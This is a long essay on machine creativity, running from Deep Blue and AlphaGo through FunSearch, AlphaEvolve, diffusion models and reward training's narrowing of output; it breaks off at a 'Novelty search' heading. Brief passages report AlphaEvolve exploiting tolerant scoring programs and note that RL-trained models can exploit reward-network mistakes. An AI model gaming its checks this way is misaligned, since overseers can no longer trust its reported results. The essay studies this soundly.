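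In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to argue that brute force can find moves that seem inspired to people. They say that Deep Blue examined two billion positions a second and used a "dumb" evaluator, which overstates the contrast between its speed and its chess knowledge. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. Its evaluator recognised about 8,000 patterns, including pawn formations and threats to the king. The evaluator was simple compared with a grandmaster's judgement, but people had put a great deal of chess knowledge into it.

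The first match also showed where this approach fails. Kasparov tried to give the computer no concrete goal to calculate towards. He wrote that it drifted without a plan when it could not find a way to win material or attack the king. In the second game he offered a pawn, and the computer took it and was left with permanent weaknesses. The chess master David Levy explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Kasparov Bedevils Deep Blue With First Win* that Kasparov's plan extended "beyond the computer's horizon". Anything beyond the final positions in the search can influence the computer's choice only if the evaluator detects signs of it in those positions.

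Kasparov wondered whether a computer's move was intelligent if he would have made the same move for completely different reasons. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he returned to the question of whether to judge intelligence by its results or by how closely it copies human thinking. He later concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue had played like a machine and won by brute force, rather than with the human creativity and intuition the field's pioneers had hoped for.

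Simonton's formula gives Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice a creativity score of zero, because the program generates every legal move and *p* is therefore 1. Simonton designed the formula for ideas in a person's head, but applying it here shows why people disagree about the case. The move was good and few opponents would have expected a computer to play it, but the program was certain to consider it. A system can therefore play surprising moves without any talent for thinking of them, as long as it has few enough options to go through them all.

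### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers had little success writing a position evaluator by hand. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to deal with both problems.

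One of these, the policy network, serves as a generator. It learned to predict the next move from millions of positions in games between strong human players, and it gives each legal move a probability, called its *prior*. Another, the value network, serves as an evaluator. It learned to estimate who will win from a given position using games the program played against itself.

AlphaGo builds up a tree of possible continuations through many *simulations*. In each one, it follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't yet explored. It scores that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end. It then uses the score to update the average for every move on the path. At each step down the tree, it chooses the move with the highest value of

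*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average score so far, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. *P* is its prior, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 5. The second term is a bonus for exploring, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most.

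In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, it played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge. Go players generally thought such a move gave away too much territory. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said it was "not a human move". AlphaGo's policy network had put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

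A simplified example shows how the search can choose such a move. Suppose the favourite move has a prior of 0.5 and an average score of 0.05, which corresponds to a 52.5% chance of winning. The unusual move has a prior of 0.0001, and its average counts as 0 because the search hasn't tried it yet.

After 100 simulations, all on the favourite, the unusual move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √100, or 0.005. The favourite's total is about 0.30, so the search keeps choosing it. Each further simulation of the favourite lowers its bonus and raises the unusual move's. After about 19,000 simulations, both totals are about 0.068, and the search tries the unusual move for the first time. It would have tried a move with a prior of 1 in 1,000 after about 800 simulations, and one with a prior of 1 in 100 after about 60.

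The evaluator's score then determines when the search tries the unusual move again. If the move scores 0 on its first try, its bonus halves and the search doesn't return to it until it has run about 58,000 simulations. If the move scores 0.1 and keeps that average, the search spends every simulation on it. After about 19,000 more simulations, it becomes the most-tried move, which is the one AlphaGo plays. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning, only 2.5 percentage points better than the favourite's.

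AlphaGo ran on dozens of specialised chips and often had minutes for a move, so it could run this many simulations. The values other than *c* and the prior are invented, and a real search considers hundreds of moves and looks many moves deep. But the example shows how a program can depart from the human games it learned from. The policy network only had to give the move a small probability, and the evaluator's scores then led the search to favour it. This almost exactly matches Yudkowsky's description of a creative surprise, a candidate that comes late in the search and ranks high once judged.

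The same mechanism can make a program overlook good moves. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move also had a prior of about 1 in 10,000, according to DeepMind. AlphaGo hadn't prepared for it, played badly afterwards and lost. A low prior saves time when a move is poor, but when the move is good, the search may not explore it enough for the evaluator to correct the mistake.

Human players learned from these programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950, using a strong Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. Human moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that had not been recorded in earlier human games, and those new moves were more often good.

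Some of this improvement may be memorisation. A move copied from a program counts as new if no human had played it before, and a program also did the grading. Professionals still found the moves worth adopting, which is hard to explain if the moves were just odd. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

### Planning inside a learned model

Deep Blue and AlphaGo could look ahead because programmers had given them the rules. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules for what will happen if it pulls a tablecloth, so to plan, it first needs a *world model*, a part of the system that predicts how an action will change a situation.

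MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns such a model as it learns to play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns what the program observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers. A second uses those numbers and a possible action to predict the next list and any reward. A third estimates from each list which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go. MuZero then runs a tree search like AlphaGo's, but over predicted lists of numbers instead of real board positions.

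MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games. Its training required the lists of numbers only to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, not to contain enough information to redraw the board. Like a chess program that looks ahead, MuZero therefore has imagination in the functional sense, but probably no mental imagery.

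Some researchers call this "imagination". *Dream to Control* (2020), by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, has "latent imagination" in its subtitle. Their program, Dreamer, learns a world model from its own experience and then practises inside it. It starts from situations it has met, predicts what would follow from a short series of actions, and uses reinforcement learning to favour the actions that lead to more predicted reward. When it acts in the real environment, it doesn't search through alternatives as MuZero does, because it has already practised in the model.

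A later version learned, without human examples, to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps. But a program that practises in its own model may learn to exploit the model's errors. A plan that works only in an inaccurate simulation is new and surprising but has no value, so the program has to keep checking its predictions against experience.

A different approach starts with simulations that people write by hand. Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, discusses systems that recognise objects by their *affordances*, meaning what people could do with them. One system detects chairs. It takes pictures of an object from several angles, builds a three-dimensional model, and simulates dropping it in various orientations to find how it can stand stably. It then drops a simulated human figure onto the object in each stable orientation.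 If the figure comes to rest sitting at least once, the system classifies the object as a chair.

This system reached 97% accuracy on a test set of 300 images after training on just 30 examples. Two neural networks that classified the same images by appearance scored 83% and 86%, and one of them had trained on almost 10,000 examples. In physical experiments with objects it had not seen before, the chair detector scored 94%. The two networks date from 2018, so we can't tell from this comparison how the system would do against current ones. The results do show that simulation can replace a lot of training data when people know which simulation to run.

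Gan argues that these simulations function like human imagination. Both represent real objects in situations that haven't occurred, and both are informative only if they start from an accurate picture and develop realistically. He also cites an experiment in which people judged whether two drawings showed the same object in different positions. People took longer the more one object was rotated relative to the other, which suggests that they were rotating one of the objects in their minds.

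He does not claim the resemblance is complete. People also use imagination to take another person's perspective, enjoy fiction and respond emotionally to scenes, and it would be strange to call a chair detector conscious just because it runs a simulation. He also points out that engineers wrote the definition of a chair into the system, which learned only the thresholds, such as how still an object must be to count as stable. It is unclear how such a method could summarise a text.

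The chair detector is an example of imagination with almost no inventiveness. It tests whether a person could sit on an object, an event that hasn't happened, and returns a yes or no. Because it doesn't judge the object by its appearance, it might accept an oddly shaped chair that no designer had made, but it would not design one unless someone added a component that generates designs.

### Scenario-building and fixed rules

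The philosopher Marta Halina makes a more ambitious case for AlphaGo in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She applies the standards of comparative psychology, the study of how different animals think. Researchers ask whether an animal solved a new problem creatively or by trial and error. One sign of creativity is *mental scenario-building*, in which the animal works through possible actions before trying any.

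Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of this. It represents sequences of moves that nobody has played, compares where they lead, and uses the comparison to choose a move. Bad moves it tries during the search don't affect the actual game. The search works the same way when it picks an ordinary move, so her argument doesn't depend on how surprised the spectators were and is stronger than one based on move 37 alone.

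She also finds that AlphaGo lacks the generality that creative problem solving in animals is supposed to have, which lets an animal use what it knows about one kind of situation to deal with another. AlphaGo can only play Go. It could not use what it has learned about surrounding territory to plan a garden fence, and it could not propose a more interesting game. Like AlphaGeometry, it is exploratory in Boden's sense because it stays within fixed rules.

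This objection still partly applies to MuZero. The same learning method works for many games, and nobody has to program the rules into its search, but engineers train a separate network for each board game and the goal still comes from outside the system. A defender of AlphaGo could reply that Lee Sedol was also playing by fixed rules when he found his 78th move, and people called it brilliant without asking him to invent a new game. This is a fair reply about whether a particular move was creative, but not about whether the player has a general ability to create, since Lee, unlike AlphaGo, could do many other things.

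### Evolving programs with language models

A search can explore many more possibilities if its candidates are computer programs, because a few lines of code can describe a huge mathematical object or a method that works on problems of any size. But changing characters in a program at random nearly always breaks it. Language models are better at generating variations because they have learned from large amounts of code, and most of their changes at least make sense.

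*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a generate-and-test system that uses a language model as the generator. People supply a program that scores solutions and a simple starting program. The system shows the language model a few of its best programs so far and asks for a better version. It runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. To avoid getting stuck on one kind of solution, it keeps several separate populations of programs and regularly replaces the weakest populations with copies from the others.

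One problem FunSearch worked on resembles the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three versions. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and mathematicians don't know how large a collection with no set can be. The largest they had found had 496 cards. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512.

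FunSearch also found new rules for packing items of various sizes into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rule does this only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually chooses a bin with more space, to avoid leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. The rule is easy to understand once explained, and people can use it without the language model.

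AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a successor, uses stronger language models and can revise whole programs instead of a single short function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers, called matrices, using 48 multiplications. The method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's method also works when the entries are complex numbers. Other researchers soon found methods with 48 multiplications that do not need complex numbers at any step.

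Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The results were worse when they removed the evolutionary loop and kept asking for changes to the original program, and also when they used only a smaller language model. So the results depend on both the language model and the process of selecting and building on earlier attempts.

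*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) reports a larger trial, in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. The team also found that it was good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring programs. For example, if a scorer tolerated small numerical errors, AlphaEvolve could produce a solution that scored well only because of those errors, and the mathematicians had to write a stricter scorer.

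These systems are a partial answer to the objection about fixed rules. The rules of Go determine the legal moves, but nobody listed the possible packing rules in advance, and a program can introduce a quantity or procedure that the researchers had not considered. People still chose each problem and wrote the test for success. This works well for packing bins or multiplying matrices, where a computer can score an attempt in seconds, but nobody has written a comparable program for judging whether a novel is good.

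## How language and image models produce new work, and what narrows it

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve get their candidates from a language model. People also ask such models directly for poems or jokes, and image models for pictures. Often no program scores the results, so whether they are new and worthwhile depends on how the network generates them.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. It reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. If token *i* has the score *sᵢ*, its probability is

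*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the tokens. *T* is the *temperature*, a positive number that the person running the model can set. The table gives the probabilities for three tokens with scores of 5, 3 and 1.

| Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
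| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token. As the temperature rises, the probabilities become more equal, until the program is almost equally likely to pick any token.

Raising the temperature makes a model's text more unusual but not necessarily more creative, because the formula uses each token's score and not the reason for that score. An apt metaphor and a typing error may have the same low score, and a higher temperature then makes both more likely by the same factor.

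Errors also add up over a passage. Suppose that at every step the token with a score of 1 would turn the sentence into nonsense. At temperature 1, a passage of 100 tokens has a 20% chance of never including it. At temperature 2, the chance is about 1 in 12,500. Boden makes the same point about combining words at random, which easily produces novelty, though most of it is worthless. High temperatures are more useful when something can test the results, as FunSearch's scoring program does.

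### The copying objection

A common objection is that a model trained on other people's work can only reproduce that work. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry jpeg" of the web. The JPEG format shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. Chiang thought that a language model loses detail in a similar way, and that it looks intelligent because it paraphrases instead of quoting. He concluded that a blurred copy of unoriginal writing is a poor starting point for original writing. A related claim is that neural networks only *interpolate*, meaning they fill in the gaps between their training examples, as you might estimate the noon temperature from readings at eleven and one.

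In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan argues that human artists also learn from other people's work, as Bob Dylan did from Woody Guthrie's, and we don't conclude that they can't create. He adds that a language model has no stored pages to copy from, because training leaves it only with statistical relationships between words. He also cites GPT-4's ability to answer questions that had not appeared in its training data, such as why an employee in a made-up story might avoid a task and later boast about avoiding it.

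The comparison with Dylan shows that learning from others doesn't rule out creativity, but it doesn't show that a model, like Dylan, adds something of its own. The point about storage doesn't answer Chiang, because a JPEG file doesn't contain the original pixels either, only numbers that a program uses to approximate them.

GPT-4's answers to new questions are better evidence, since a summary of the web can't contain the answer to a question that nobody has asked. It's hard to know whether a question is new, though, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on data they control.

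### How an image model departs from its training images

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds more and more random noise to an image until only static is left. A neural network learns to estimate how each pixel of a noisy image should change to make the image look more like the training images. To make a new image, the program starts with random static and applies the network's estimated changes in many small steps.

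In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could never produce anything new. For any finite set of training images, there is a mathematically perfect way to remove the noise. At each step, it calculates how likely each training image is to be the one underneath the noise, and moves the picture towards each image in proportion to that likelihood. As the picture gets closer to one image, that image has more influence on the next step, until the picture becomes an exact copy of it. Any originality in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from the model's failure to learn its task perfectly.

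Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of *convolutional* networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, which means the network changes each pixel based only on the pixels around it. The second is that it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture, so it largely ignores where a pixel is, except near the edges. A model with only the second feature could produce only shifted copies of its training images. A model with only the first could combine patches from different images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. A model with both can put a patch from any part of any training image anywhere in the new picture.

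In their simplest example, the training set contains two pictures, one all black and one all white, and the network processes neighbourhoods of three by three pixels. In the finished picture, every pixel must match the colour of most of its neighbourhood. A single black pixel on a white background breaks this rule, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide follow it. A picture 32 pixels wide can hold at least 65,536 such stripe patterns, all but two of which are new.

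Given the training images and some starting static, the theory calculates the individual picture a network should produce, without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli only had to measure the size of the neighbourhood at each stage from real networks. They gave the theory and trained networks the same static and compared the results using *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match. Their summary gives typical values of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four sets of small images, which included handwritten digits, clothes and faces, although some figures in the body of the paper are nearer 0.90. The theory also predicted a familiar fault, the three-legged trousers that the trained networks produced. Late in the process the neighbourhoods are only about five pixels wide, so the network can form a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are already there.

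Most current image generators also use *attention*, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one network with attention, the theory's typical *r*² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for predictions that assumed pure copying. The network often seemed to turn the theory's jumble of patches into a recognisable object. No one has yet explained how it does this, and this step may affect the picture's quality more than the patches do.

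Kamb and Ganguli's results support part of the copying objection. The small networks build their pictures from pieces of the training images, and Chiang was right that what looks new comes from inexact reproduction. But blurring is the wrong description, because the networks make sharp patterns that appear in neither the black picture nor the white one. A blur of the two would be grey, as would a point halfway between them. In Boden's terms the networks' work is combinational, but only in a weak sense, because nothing in the process selects the combinations that have a point. Kamb and Ganguli also note that other researchers have found trained diffusion models reproducing training images, so a network can copy without storing files.

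### Finding the punchline first

Language models have a different difficulty. They write from left to right, but the end of a text sometimes has to shape its beginning. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this riddle as an example: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents it has to find the word that connects shoes with spies before writing the question.

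Nagarajan and colleagues built miniature versions of such tasks, in which a program can check exactly whether an output is new. In one, made-up symbols stand for parents and their children. Each training example lists two children and then the parent they share, just as the riddle mentions shoes and spies before sneakers, and the model has to produce other correct triples. In another, the model has to find three symbols that are all linked to each other. In two more, it has to produce a jumbled list of links that would form a circle or a line if put in the right order.

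A model's score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another. For example, if 80 of 100 outputs are correct, but 50 of those are copies of training examples and another 10 are repeats, the model scores 20%.

Language models are usually trained to predict each token from the ones before it. By the time the model has to predict the parent, it has already seen both children, so it only needs to look up which parent they share. It gets no practice in choosing a parent first and then picking two of its children. Instead, it has to learn separately which children can follow which others. A parent with 100 children has 100 links to them, but those children form 9,900 ordered pairs.

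Other kinds of training helped. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) partly on predicting all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones, its score rose nearly fivefold on the first two tasks. Diffusion models for text, which fill in a whole sequence together over several steps, scored up to five times as high as ordinary models of about the same size. In nearly every case, models trained the ordinary way failed mainly by repeating their training examples rather than by writing nonsense. This is further evidence that a network's output isn't necessarily new just because the network stores no text.

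Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a new way to add randomness, which they call *seed-conditioning*. They put a meaningless random string before every training example and gave the trained model a new string for each output. The model produced varied and original answers even when it always picked the highest-scoring token. Without these strings, the larger model produced almost nothing original at any temperature they tried. Seed-conditioning may work because a random string at the start lets the model settle on a single plan, whereas temperature adds randomness at every token, including those that should follow from a plan already made. The researchers say they don't yet understand why strings unrelated to the examples work so well.

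It isn't clear how much of this carries over to ordinary writing. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles, predicting several tokens at once made the summaries only slightly more varied, and only in larger models. They expect the gap on the miniature tasks to shrink as the training data grows. They also didn't test models that write out their reasoning first. Such a model could find the ending first, by listing words that connect shoes with spies and picking "sneakers", and then write the riddle. They doubt that this is efficient when there are a great many possible plans.

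### Imagination and hallucination

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they invent a fact, a quotation or a piece of software and present it as real. The same sampling produces their good inventions, so more imaginative models might hallucinate more. In September 2026, Tang, Li and colleagues tested this on 79 language models in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*.

Tang and colleagues gave every model the same 80 prompts. One kind of prompt asks for a clever solution to a practical problem using only listed objects. An unexpected use of a listed object counts as imagination, and relying on an unlisted one counts as hallucination. A program scored each answer for both. The researchers compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods, which gave 189 correlations. Only 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those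 were negative. For example, models that wrote more inventive stories within a set of given facts also added fewer unsupported details. They conclude that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination.

That conclusion is stronger than their results support. Under two of the scoring methods, an answer earns credit for imagination only to the extent that it follows the prompt, and one of these methods also subtracts a measure of hallucination. The scoring itself is therefore likely to produce some negative correlation, and only 6 of the 22 negative results came from the method that does neither. General ability could also explain much of the pattern, since a better model may be both more inventive and more careful. The overall correlation was −0.41, but it shrank to −0.09 after adjustment for ability. The 22 individual results held up after this adjustment, which may be too severe because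 the measure of ability partly reflected imagination. When people rated the answers instead, the correlation was only −0.14.

The results make it unlikely that a model has to hallucinate more to be more imaginative. But they come from comparing models, so they can't show whether imagination and hallucination have separate sources inside a model. A model could generate both in the same way and differ from other models mainly in how well it keeps to what the prompt allows. The difference would then lie in something like an evaluator, even if no separate part of the network evaluates the output.

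### How reward training narrows the output

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The training then tries to maximise

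average reward − β × average of log(*p* / *p*₀)

where *p* is the new probability of an answer, *p*₀ is its old probability, and both averages are over the new model's answers. The number β (beta) sets the price of drifting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that without such a penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit mistakes in the reward network.

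At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(*p* / *p*₀) must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

*p* = *p*₀ × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full proof. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out, physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. The temperature formula has the same form, with token scores in place of rewards and *T* in place of β.

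Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. With β at 0.1, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.50 to 0.73. With β at 0.02, it rises to 0.99, and the other two almost disappear even though their rewards are nearly as high. The formula divides the gap between rewards by β, so when β is small, even a tiny gap can give one answer almost all the probability.

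The extra 0.1 in the example may not reflect quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. If the extra 0.1 comes from this bias, the training removes two answers just because they are unfamiliar.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer. On this view, the penalty for drift only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully to prevent it.

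The choice of training data also affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 through successive stages of training. Two lines of the model both learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, but they used different data and lost different amounts of variety. So the reward formula describes one cause of narrowing, but a model may already have lost some variety before reinforcement learning starts.

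### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Narrowing matters less if reward training also teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They measure *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

The choice of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 1% before training. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 72% chance of solving B, so its pass@128 is 86%. The trained model's pass@128 is 50%, because it never solves B.

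Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base models they started from on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

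Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, with sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. They also found that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

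Lost randomness accounts for only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model left success on one attempt about the same but made pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, much lower. That is hard to explain if the penalty only keeps the model closer to where it started.

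The formula seems to complicate the idea that training only sharpens what is already there. Suppose a base model finds the right solution once in a million attempts, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.05. The formula then gives the right solution a probability of 99.8%. This is technically only sharpening, but in practice nobody would have got that solution from the base model. Because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, it is more useful to ask what training can find.

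In practice, training has trouble finding solutions that a model very rarely produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a common method that makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares every reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per round, a model that succeeds once in a million tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in a thousand rounds. AlphaGo Zero didn't face this problem when it learned Go by playing itself, because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

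Some researchers nevertheless report that reinforcement learning produces new solutions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes one such result from ProRL, a 2025 project. ProRL's developers argue that after long enough reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this could happen because training improves a model at small sub-tasks it can already solve, and the model then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model didn't produce. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time.

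Cai and colleagues extended the range of their models by training them on worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that a model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had failed to solve in 256, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This agrees with an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger one. It doesn't show that a model can discover them alone, since the missing ideas came from the teacher.

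These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Short training on problems the model already solves sometimes will mostly make it solve them more reliably. Longer training may extend what it can solve if easier problems lead up to harder ones. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models, so their results don't set a limit for the much larger training runs of 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning: A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make* (2026) still describes the question as open, though its subtitle suggests a middle position.

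### Getting variety back

Some proposed remedies change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* recommends dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success counts for more than a common one. The model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the shares would be about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. This preserves good alternatives, but also mediocre ones, since an outcome with half the reward of another would still appear half as often.

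*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards a model for solutions whose internal representations differ from those of its other solutions. Like novelty search, this encourages the model to explore, but the different solutions it finds aren't necessarily better.

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt to try to get more varied answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends *verbalized sampling*, in which a user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that a model that gives almost the same joke every time may still be able to list others.

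The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers at once. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could give up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, it covered 94% of the possible answers with the plain request and 92% with the best version of verbalized sampling. A smaller model, Llama 8B, covered 97% and 98%. Much of the benefit may come from writing the answers in a single list, where the model can use its earlier answers as context for the next one.

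## Whether a narrow goal or domain confines a system to logic

A machine with a narrow job or goal isn't necessarily limited to logic, even though Deep Blue only chose chess moves and reinforcement learning can leave a language model returning to the same few solutions. "Limited to logic" could mean that a system works in a restricted domain, that it can output only what a checker approves, or that it cannot generate candidates that aren't obvious. People have built systems of all three kinds, but only the last of these limits does much to prevent invention inside the domain.

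### Domains, checkers and missing generators

A system restricted to one domain can still be inventive within it. AlphaGo could not write a sentence or plan a journey, but it found move 37. The room for invention depends on the domain. Noughts and crosses has almost nothing left to discover, whereas a program that can only write proofs in Lean works in a language that can express most of mathematics.

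A checker restricts what a system outputs, not what it considers beforehand. It can even make wild guesses more useful. If a generator finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it.

A system whose output must pass a checker can't deliver anything the checker can't judge. Lean can confirm a theorem, but it can't confirm that a conjecture is interesting, that a definition is worth adopting or that a poem is any good. A system with a strict checker can also lose good ideas when the arguments containing them are rejected. A strict checker would have rejected Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, but Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map. A system can avoid losing such ideas if it keeps its failed attempts and learns from them.

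A system without a component that proposes non-obvious candidates is also easy to build. AlphaGeometry without its language model is one, and it still solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. Such a system can find whatever deduction and exhaustive listing can reach, which usually excludes proofs that need a clever lemma. Faster computers extend what these methods can find. Deep Blue could find a surprising pawn move by listing possible moves, and a fast deduction engine combined with random points solved 25 of the same 30 problems.

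Listing every possible answer doesn't work for most tasks people want a broadly capable system to do. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so a program that writes even dull prose needs a generator that favors sensible ones. A language model that always picks the most probable token comes close to a generator that proposes only obvious things. But if the same model samples at random many times, it will sometimes produce something unlikely, and a checker can pick out the unlikely answers that work. It would therefore be hard to keep a system that is competent at everything from ever proposing something unexpected, even if its builders wanted to.

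### Novelty search

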